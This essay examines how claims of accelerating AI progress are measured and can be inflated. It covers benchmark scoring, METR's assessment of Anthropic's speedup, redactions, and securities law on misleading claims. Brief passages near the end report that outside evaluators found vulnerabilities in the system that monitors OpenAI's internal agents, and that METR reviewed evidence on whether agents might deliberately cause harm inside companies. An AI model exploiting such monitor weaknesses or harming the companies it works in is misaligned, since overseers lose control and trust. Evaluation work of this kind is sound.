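A developer can raise a score by giving the model extra attempts. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. If it answers five times and the developer submits the most common answer, it will score at least 68%. If the developer counts a question as correct when any of the five answers is right, the model will score 99%. All three figures are accurate, but a reader who compares one company's 99% with another's 60% will be misled. Epoch AI found no evidence that developers had inflated their GPQA scores by taking the most common answer. Developers can also choose settings that raise the score, such as letting the model reason for longer or use tools.

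A company can also raise its score by testing a specially tuned model. In April 2025 Meta publicised a high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked far lower. Meta's announcement called the entry experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. Maverick's GPQA score was accurate to within Epoch AI's margin of error, so a company that misleads on one test can still be reliable on another.

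Companies can also choose which benchmarks to advertise. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. OpenAI could have made Astra look further ahead by quoting only its mathematics scores.

Even an honest average over many benchmarks may exaggerate how useful a model is at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of the longest task a model could complete with 80% reliability. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data suggested, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the benchmarks implied that a model could handle a 40-hour task, OpenAI's staff would have got 80% reliability only on tasks of a little over an hour.

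Some of this gap comes from extrapolating beyond the tasks in the original tests, which isn't the companies' fault. Naam also found that the gap had been growing, which would suggest scores are rising faster than usefulness. But staff may have been giving their agents harder tasks as the agents improved, and that would make progress at work look slower than it was.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

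A single benchmark is a poor guide to the pace of progress over several years, because it is too hard for every model at first and later the best models get nearly everything right. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, went from scores in the low single digits to saturation in two years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying idea, which is to put models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale. The expected score is

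score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models don't have to take the same tests, provided that other models' results link the tests they did take.

Here are the expected scores on two invented benchmarks, with *a* set to 0.1:

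| Model's capability | Older benchmark (difficulty 140) | Newer benchmark (difficulty 170) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 2% |
| 150 | 73% | 12% |
| 170 | 95% | 50% |

Capability rises by 20 points at each step, but scores on the older benchmark rise by 46 and then 22 percentage points, so progress seems to slow. Scores on the newer one rise by 10 and then 38, so progress seems to speed up. A company could make steady progress look like acceleration by quoting only the newer benchmark, which the index is designed to prevent.

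Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 174 isn't 16% better than GPT-5. Differences between scores may not be comparable either. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that a temperature scale does. If ten points near 160 represented half as much real improvement as ten points near 130, a company could gain points twice as fast without its real progress speeding up. If they represented more improvement, the index would understate the acceleration. This is a serious problem for calculating precisely how much progress has sped up, but the index is still useful for ranking models.

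Anthropic's version, the AECI, includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones. This gives the company more data about its own models, but outsiders can't reproduce the scores or compare them directly with Epoch AI's.

### Where the line bends

An acceleration ratio is the slope of the trend after some break date divided by the slope before it. Suppose a company released models with these scores:

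| Date | Score |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | 120 |
| January 2025 | 132 |
| July 2025 | 138 |
| January 2026 | 148 |
| July 2026 | 156 |

It also has an unreleased model that scored 162 in July 2026. The simplest way to estimate each slope is to draw a straight line between the first and last points of the period:

| Break date | Points per year before | Points per year after, released models | Ratio | Points per year after, with unreleased model | Ratio |
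|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 12 | 16 | 1.3 | 20 | 1.7 |
| July 2025 | 12 | 18 | 1.5 | 24 | 2.0 |
| January 2026 | 14 | 16 | 1.1 | 28 | 2.0 |

The company can report anything from "barely faster" to "twice as fast" without changing any scores. Fitting the lines by regression would make them only slightly less dependent on the end points, because there are so few models.

Adding the unreleased model is reasonable, since it's the best evidence of what the company can now build, but its date should be comparable to the released models' dates. If the released models had each been finished three months before their release, the unreleased one would belong in October. With the break in July 2025, the ratio would then be 1.6 instead of 2.0.

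Anthropic's real figures have been just as sensitive to the choice of break date. In April, its system card for Mythos Preview gave ratios for several dates. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The second line was so steep because it depended on a very short period that ended with one exceptional model. To its credit, Anthropic published the range and said it didn't know whether the trend would continue.

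The ratio also depends on whether the fitted line may jump as well as change slope. When METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before, it allowed a change of slope but no jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried other versions of the same chart and got a ratio of 1.63 with a jump at Mythos and 1.69 with a ten-week delay before the new slope began. All of these choices are defensible, and progress sped up considerably under each of them. But only a reader who already knows the arguments would see that the chart is also consistent with a figure well below two.

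### Have scores been rising faster?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoided choosing a break by eye. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier scores, ranging from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity on a particular date, and checked how well each predicted later scores. It did this for four measures:

- the ECI
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
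- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks

The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from drawing one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for earlier models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise rate.

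WeirdML scores showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't concentrated their training on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress sped up by 90% on the ECI, starting in April 2024, and by 40% on the time horizon, starting in October 2024. A company could quote either figure for the industry, depending on whether it wanted the speedup to look large or small.

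By late 2026 the scores were much higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. The record was higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted, but they cautioned that it was "just one data point".

The raw scores of the industry's best models don't clearly show a second acceleration. They took about 14 months to rise from 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) to 150 (GPT-5, August 2025), and about 12 months to rise from 154 (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) to 174. The second rise looks slightly faster, but that depends on using GPT-5 as the endpoint of the first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 149 on what appears to be the same scale. If o3 replaces GPT-5 in the comparison,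 the first rise is faster.

A company's scores can start rising faster without the industry's best score doing so, because the company may only be catching up. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI accounted for most of the 2024 acceleration. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, in late 2025. So each company seems to have sped up once, at different times, and the frontier isn't moving four times as fast as it originally did.

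Newer models may also be getting too capable for the tests to measure. METR found that Mythos Preview could manage tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

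### What else could have caused the speedup?

The large acceleration of 2024 can't have come mainly from AI agents doing research, because agents weren't yet good enough. People found a new way to train models. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text but scored 127 and 149 on general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever works.

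nostalgebraist suspects that the same thing happened to Anthropic a year later, once it had scaled up this kind of training. If so, the company's 2025 acceleration tells us little about AI speeding up research. It might also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, reports that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, since a company can't keep multiplying that share.

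However, reinforcement learning can't explain everything. In November, OpenAI published its models' *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that a closely related measure had fallen 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 as before (0.156 a year instead of 0.022), even without counting an unreleased model. AI help with research is one possible cause of the faster fall. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own codebase, so training on more code of a similar kind could also have lowered it.

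A company that buys or prepares better data can advance faster without its researchers becoming more productive. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of data and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, while newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Those ratios may not hold for the largest models.

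Training compute is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's progress. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated their training compute.

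The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the Mythos and Fable models could still have used more than that, and these are the models that make Anthropic's recent trend so steep. Kaplan's statement is also about the share of progress that comes from algorithms, and algorithms could account for most of the progress every year without that progress getting faster.

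It also doesn't settle who or what found the algorithms. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company that can run more experiments will find more improvements even if its staff work no faster. Bogaart and colleagues report that the world's supply of new computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. So a sudden increase in the supply of chips doesn't explain faster progress across the industry, but a single company can still increase its share. Kaplan's account also suits Anthropic, since investors will pay more for a lead in research than for a large bill for chips. Outsiders have no way to check his account, though Anthropic's interest in it isn't a reason to think it's false.

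Hiring is another possible cause. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, and notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring as a major factor. A burst of hiring could bend the trend line, though steady growth might not.

Finally, companies may have become better at training for the tests. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. This needn't involve cheating, because a model that practises programming does get better at it. But its score may rise faster than its ability to choose good experiments, a skill that is harder to check and may matter more for research.

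To separate these causes, an outsider would need each company's spending on training and experiments, its number of researchers, and the dates when staff began using each model. The dates matter because a new agent takes time to affect finished models, so a trend that bends in the month staff get it is probably bending for another reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their loss curves, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have. Anthropic's chart also includes three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

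### Claude's 52-fold speedup

Anthropic's June essay reports a 52-fold speedup, up from about threefold eleven months earlier, on a direct test of one part of AI research. Each model is given the same training program to speed up, and its version has to pass the same checks. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

Claude's version of the program is 13 times as fast as the skilled researcher's, but that doesn't mean Claude is 13 times as good. If the original program takes 100 minutes, the researcher's version takes 25 and Claude's takes about two, so Claude's saves only about 31% more time (98 minutes instead of 75). The 13-fold figure is relevant for someone who wants to run the program thousands of times, and the 31% figure for someone who will run it once. The researcher might also have achieved much more than a fourfold speedup with another week,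 and Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude took or what it cost.

Within a year, Claude's performance on the same task went from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far above it. This is good evidence that AI can now do a well-defined piece of research engineering that used to need an expert.

But the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, as Anthropic acknowledges. For a program to run 52 times as fast, about 98% of its original running time must have been avoidable. Experts have already worked for years on a company's main training code. If only a fifth of its running time were still avoidable, the best possible speedup would be 1.25-fold. The goal was also fixed in advance, so the test can't show whether Claude would have known which program was worth speeding up.

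Anthropic put its warning about misreading the 52-fold result in a footnote, and HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* repeated the figure without the warning. The article did mention that lines of code overstate productivity, a caveat Anthropic had put in the main text.

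## Outside assessments with access to company data

In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine much of the data an outsider would need to separate these causes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR published its assessment on 5 November. No other AI company appears to have let an outsider publish an estimate of how much its progress has sped up.

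### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall speedup | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
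| Growth of AECI scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| AI's share of the current speedup | Perhaps 80% |

The first row is a judgement, which Brinsa attributes to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. The AECI figures are measurements, but they depend a good deal on method. The confidence interval covers only chance variation in the scores, given the way METR chose to draw its trend lines. Other defensible ways of drawing them gave results as low as 1.1, so the interval alone wrongly suggests that the data rule out a very small speedup.

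The 1.4 could be lower than the 1.9 because Anthropic's models had been improving more slowly than the industry's. For example, if Anthropic's models gained 15 points a year before October 2025, the industry's gained 20, and Anthropic's now gain 28, then Anthropic's current pace is about 1.9 times its own earlier pace but only 1.4 times the industry's. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how fast it was improving, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor baseline and 1.4 is probably too low.

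METR could chart unreleased models more easily than outsiders could because it knew the day each one became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa points out that this date puts the unreleased models on the same timeline as the released ones. Adding the newest internal models didn't change the measured speedup much. According to Mowshowitz, it rose to about 1.9 from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had already reported in the system card for one of its smaller Haiku models.

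All of this concerns tasks with clear answers. METR was unsure how closely the scores track ability at messier real-world work. It also noted that the best models were nearing the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

The 80% estimate is much weaker than the 1.9, at least for readers who have only the public version. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably helped start it in late 2025, and that AI was now mostly responsible for sustaining it. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this. EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) that METR had cited no decisive evidence about the cause. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple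 plausible interpretations".

Ruling out training compute also doesn't answer Tadepalli's objection, which is about the compute researchers use for experiments. A company could give its researchers far more computing power to test ideas while training its final models on the same schedule as before.

According to METR, AI working alone had yet to make a major contribution to the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers told METR of "signs of life" that it might soon do so. So if METR's 80% is right, nearly all of the effect must have come from AI making human researchers faster.

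"Twice as fast, mostly because of AI" is also easy to misread as "AI has doubled Anthropic's speed". If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would still have been 1.2 times as fast without AI. AI then multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Total speedup | AI's factor if its share is 80% | AI's factor if its share is 50% |
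|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

METR would not have been surprised by any of the three totals, and Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. Taken together, these views imply that AI could have made Anthropic's progress anywhere from slightly faster to a little more than twice as fast.

### Was METR independent?

METR took no money from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models. For this assessment, it used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data. If its team used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher, about $600 a day at list prices, the tokens were worth roughly $80,000. That seems too little to buy a favourable report, particularly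 from an organisation that also gets tokens from Anthropic's competitors.

The prospect of a job at the company is a bigger temptation for outside evaluators. One member of METR's team had been discussing a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. Anthropic pays its staff generously in shares, and the people who can judge how fast an AI company's research is progressing are often the people it wants to hire. Anthropic supports a rule against evaluators owning shares, but such a rule doesn't cover shares they may hope to receive later as employees.

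METR also depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could make companies less willing to give it access again. Anthropic had invited METR and could refuse individual requests. It didn't give METR a chance to try the unreleased models, though Brinsa adds that METR hadn't asked to.

Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. The check was relevant because a company can speed up its progress by moving compute from safety research to capabilities research. But even a large shift would probably explain little of a doubling in the pace of progress. If the share going to capabilities rose from 60% to 80%, capabilities researchers would have a third more compute, and Greenblatt's formula implies that overall progress would be about 9% faster. METR had not reached any conclusion on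 the split when Anthropic dropped the check, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding. Dropping the check was still odd in a study of this kind, and Bot Mutiny gives no reason for it.

There is fairly good evidence that METR reports what it finds. In May it published its opinion that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR does have an incentive to find rapid acceleration, because that makes an organisation that studies AI risk look more necessary. But it also found that AI was slowing programmers down in early 2025, and Mowshowitz says its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, which makes that finding less likely to be wishful thinking.

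METR's terms have improved as well. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part of it. They saw only the company's internal risk report. For the November assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

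Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review and most of the key evidence from the November one, but the November assessment was still far more informative because METR had seen much more. A company that shows an evaluator nothing sensitive will have nothing to redact, so the amount redacted is a poor measure of a company's openness.

### What the redactions imply

METR said the evidence it had seen but couldn't describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. It wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

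Normally, investors should count it against a company if it withholds evidence. Suppose a company's true speedup is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5, it wants to look fast, and it can prove its speedup at no cost. If investors assumed that a silent company had the average speedup, 1.75, companies at 2.0 and 2.5 would publish their proof. Investors would then realise that silent companies average only 1.25, so a company at 1.5 would publish too. Only a company at 1.0 would have nothing to gain from publishing, so investors could treat silence as an admission that the speedup is 1.0.

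Investors can infer less from a company withholding its evidence when that evidence would reveal something valuable. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have strong evidence of acceleration, and the other 50 have weak evidence and all withhold it. If secrecy didn't matter much, perhaps five of the companies with strong evidence would also withhold it, and a company that withheld its evidence would have only a 9% chance of having strong evidence (5 out of 55). If 40 withheld it to protect their methods, the chance would be 44% (40 out of 90), only slightly below the 50% that investors started with. The second case seems closer to the truth for AI companies, because their best evidence of fast research is often a description of what their researchers discovered.

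Companies also have to worry about theft. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models in March and run up a large bill. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. Even a company that trusted METR completely might reasonably want to limit what METR stored.

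Anthropic has given the same commercial reason for withholding evidence that pointed the other way. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage showing that in April the company withheld details of what it called its most direct evidence that people, not AI, were behind Mythos Preview's gains. The details it withheld in November apparently supported a large role for AI. If Anthropic were hiding only what contradicted its public position, METR would presumably have found the November evidence less convincing. Together, the two cases make the commercial explanation more believable.

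Still, Anthropic decides what counts as a secret, and its decisions can change. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, gave "compute or training information" as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to share. Less than two months later, Kaplan published an upper limit on the training compute of most 2026 Claude models. The company may have decided that the benefits of disclosure now outweighed the harms. But outsiders can't tell which of November's redactions would have been harmless to publish. Some could probably have been replaced with less revealing figures. For example, an index of algorithmic progress, set to 100 in October 2025, would show whether research was speeding up without showing how.

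METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it, so the redactions are less suspicious than withheld evidence usually is. METR wrote that the missing material was the most informative evidence for its conclusions, which Mowshowitz takes to mean that the full case is stronger than the public one. The redactions give readers who trust METR's competence and honesty little reason to lower their estimates.

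Information that METR never saw is a bigger concern than the redactions. If Anthropic had refused to share, say, a discouraging internal study of how much AI helps, METR's conclusion would be too high and no redaction would show it. METR said its access had exceeded its expectations, and the interviews made it harder to hide a major finding. But METR could only interview about 15 people at a company of more than 5,000.

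### How people reacted

Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR estimated a speedup of 2. His forecast may have missed by less than these figures suggest. If he meant only the speedup caused by AI, the comparable figure from METR's central estimates is about 1.7. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, that figure falls to 1.3, which is within his range. His forecast is therefore wrong mainly if METR is right about how much of the acceleration AI caused, which outsiders can't check.

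Cotra called the assessment the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. METR's central estimate doesn't quite establish her conclusion that Anthropic had already crossed its acceleration threshold. The threshold depends on the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI helped much, while METR used the pace over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had sustained a faster pace for part of that period, the ratio that matters for the policy would be lower than 1.9.

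However, expected progress also matters. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, so Cotra is probably right.

Mowshowitz was less surprised and made only minor changes to his expectations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thought the finding was significant despite the redactions. He argued that it made two questions for regulators more pressing: what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, and what a meaningful independent evaluation would require.

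News coverage sometimes misstated the baseline. Chan and Huamani wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as "a year ago". The faster trend had already begun by November 2025, so a literal reader would think Anthropic had doubled a pace that was already fast.

### Checks that need no access

Outsiders can follow AI companies' revenue without anyone's permission, and large customers are hard to fool for long. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he had data for.

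That looks like acceleration, but Todd points out that Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The total can speed up merely because the faster company becomes a larger part of it. Suppose one company starts with revenue of $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold:

| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth in total |
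|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10bn | $1bn | $11bn | |
| 1 | $35bn | $10bn | $45bn | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | $123bn | $100bn | $223bn | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | $429bn | $1,000bn | $1,429bn | 6.4-fold |

Neither company has sped up at all.

Revenue is also a bad guide to the speed of research over periods as short as METR's. Anthropic's annualized rate of revenue growth fell from about 35-fold in the second quarter of 2026 to less than fivefold in the third, in the same months that METR thought the company's research was going twice as fast as before. Sales depend on prices, competitors and how much computing power a company has to serve customers. Over several years they can show that AI is becoming more useful, but they can't show whether research has sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 2.

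Scores of released models are closer to what METR measured. They would have shown most of the speedup in Anthropic's case, if the 1.7 in the Haiku card is a fair guide. But they arrive late and leave out any model that a company doesn't release. Nobody can tell from scores alone what caused a speedup, either. Epoch AI notes that several changes came within a few months of each other when scores began to rise faster in 2024: models started to reason at length, companies used more reinforcement learning, and models used more computing power to answer each question.

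### Metrics, evaluators and subpoenas

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure the automation of AI research and that better access to indicators would be valuable. The share of research that AI performs, which Anthropic wants the public to be able to track, would reveal as little about speed as AI's share of code does. A more useful set might be:

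| Metric | What it would help to show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of internal models, dated by when most staff got them | Whether releases hide an acceleration | The tests are becoming too easy |
| Compute used for experiments | How much of a speedup came from more compute | Rivals learn the company's priorities |
| Number of capabilities researchers | How much came from hiring | Job titles are vague |
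| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | How fast algorithms are improving | Sensitive, and hard to measure |
| Share of research tasks that AI finishes without help | How close research is to full automation | Staff give AI harder tasks as it improves |

Companies could publish the first and third fairly safely and give the others to auditors or a government agency. If all companies had to use the same definitions, they would lose much of their freedom to pick the most flattering measure.

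CSET warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because people with different expectations also make different assumptions about how AI research works. In the dispute over METR's 80% figure, for example, Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic sped up but disagrees about how to divide the credit when AI leads a company to buy more compute for its researchers. More data on compute would narrow that dispute, but the two sides would still have to agree on what "caused by AI" means.

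Embedded evaluators can see things that no list of metrics would include. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that it was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Evaluators who stay for years can notice when a company changes a definition or stops collecting an awkward statistic, but they may also grow sympathetic to colleagues they see every day.

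*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued in September, six weeks before METR published its assessment, that talk of verifying and auditing was premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk and there are no settled methods for testing them. Cotra also argued that a field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on experts' opaque judgement. METR's assessment of acceleration was such a judgement, though this was not METR's fault. Her objection is a little weaker for speed than for the risk of losing control of AI, because people roughly agree on how to plot benchmark scores, but it applies fully to the question of what AI contributed.

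Congress could subpoena material that Anthropic would never volunteer. Mowshowitz wants legislators to read the full version of METR's assessment, along with whatever else Amodei and the company know. Legislators could also ask which requests Anthropic had refused, which is what METR's readers most need to know. But few members of Congress could interpret an unlabelled chart of algorithmic progress without help, and sensitive documents might leak to the rivals Anthropic is worried about. A subpoena would probably work best if a second group of experts read the documents and reported whether they agreed with METR, because two teams that reached the same number separately would be much more convincing than one.

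### Checks at other companies

METR has worked with most of Anthropic's main competitors, but its list of publications includes an acceleration assessment only for Anthropic:

| Company | Published outside estimate of its speedup | Other outside access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, November 2026 | Reviews of risk reports, tests of internal models and of the systems that monitor AI agents |
| OpenAI | None apparent | Tests of internal models and of the systems that monitor AI agents |
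| Google DeepMind | None apparent | Tests of internal models |
| Meta | None apparent | Tests of internal models |
| xAI | None apparent | Not among the companies in METR's joint exercise |

METR's first Frontier Risk Report was a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested the companies' internal models, read the models' reasoning, and reviewed private evidence on whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. Each company could decide which of its private evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. The exercise shows that these four companies will let the same outsider examine unreleased models under similar terms, though METR did not measure how fast research was going.

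METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the system in use, but METR had not verified this. OpenAI's figures on how AI speeds up research, including the 3.1 workdays and its agents' success rates, have had no comparable outside examination.

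An equivalent assessment of OpenAI would take two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a person-year, a trivial expense for a company that is about to ask the public for money. OpenAI would have to give up some secrecy and accept that the assessment might find slower progress than investors hope for, or progress fast enough to alarm regulators. Google and Meta have less need to reassure investors about their research, so they will probably be slower to volunteer. Anthropic says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company could keep that promise with a safety review that does not cover how fast its research is going.

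## Legal penalties for misleading claims

An AI company can refuse an outside assessment of its speedup, but it is still subject to the law on misleading investors. In the United States, a statement to investors is generally unlawful if it is false or misleading about something *material*, meaning something a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

Two federal rules matter most. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans deception in connection with buying or selling shares. It applies to both private and listed companies, and it covers blog posts and interviews as well as official filings. But investors who sue under it must show that the speaker meant to deceive them or was reckless about the truth. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers only registration statements, such as an S-1. Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements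 of Opinion Under Section 11* explains that investors who sue under Section 11 don't have to prove an intent to defraud, or even that they relied on the statement.

A speedup figure could easily be material. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. In the earlier hypothetical, investors saw only a 5% chance that AI would take over most of the work of improving AI, but each additional percentage point was worth $90 billion to them, or about 6% of the company's value.

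Companies can usually stay silent. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that saying nothing isn't fraud under the main Section 10(b) rule, although a half-truth can be. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI therefore don't break that rule just by not publishing an estimate of their speedup. OpenAI could probably also have lawfully published only its agents' 79% success rate at monitoring training runs, but calling that rate typical of how agents perform at research would have been riskier.

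### Vague praise and sincere opinions

Courts tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague praise, or *puffery*, because they think no reasonable investor relies on it. OpenAI's report of "strong progress" towards an automated researcher would probably count as puffery. Anthropic's statement that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before probably wouldn't, since someone with the records could check it. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, although precise claims are more useful to readers.

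"We estimate that our research is twice as fast" is precise but also an opinion. In the leading case on opinions, *Omnicare* (2015), a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes had told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

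A sincere opinion can still mislead by what it leaves out. Mintz (2015) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's reasoning that an investor may take an opinion "to convey facts about how the speaker has formed the opinion". One of her examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or after a lawyer has advised the opposite. But the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held that an opinion isn't misleading simply because the company knows "some fact cutting the other way".

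Suppose an S-1 contains the sentence "We estimate that our research is twice as fast as it was a year ago" and leaves out one of these facts:

| Omitted fact | Is the sentence misleading? |
|---|---|
| One of five internal estimates was 1.3, and the other four were between 1.8 and 2.3. | Probably not. Investors expect some evidence to point the other way. |
| Nobody measured anything, and an executive picked the number. | Probably. The word "estimate" suggests that somebody did some work. |
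| The company's own measurement team spent three months on the question and arrived at 1.2. | Probably. This is close to ignoring a lawyer's advice. |
| The figure comes from a survey about how quickly staff finish their tasks. | Quite possibly. The survey measured something other than the speed of research. |

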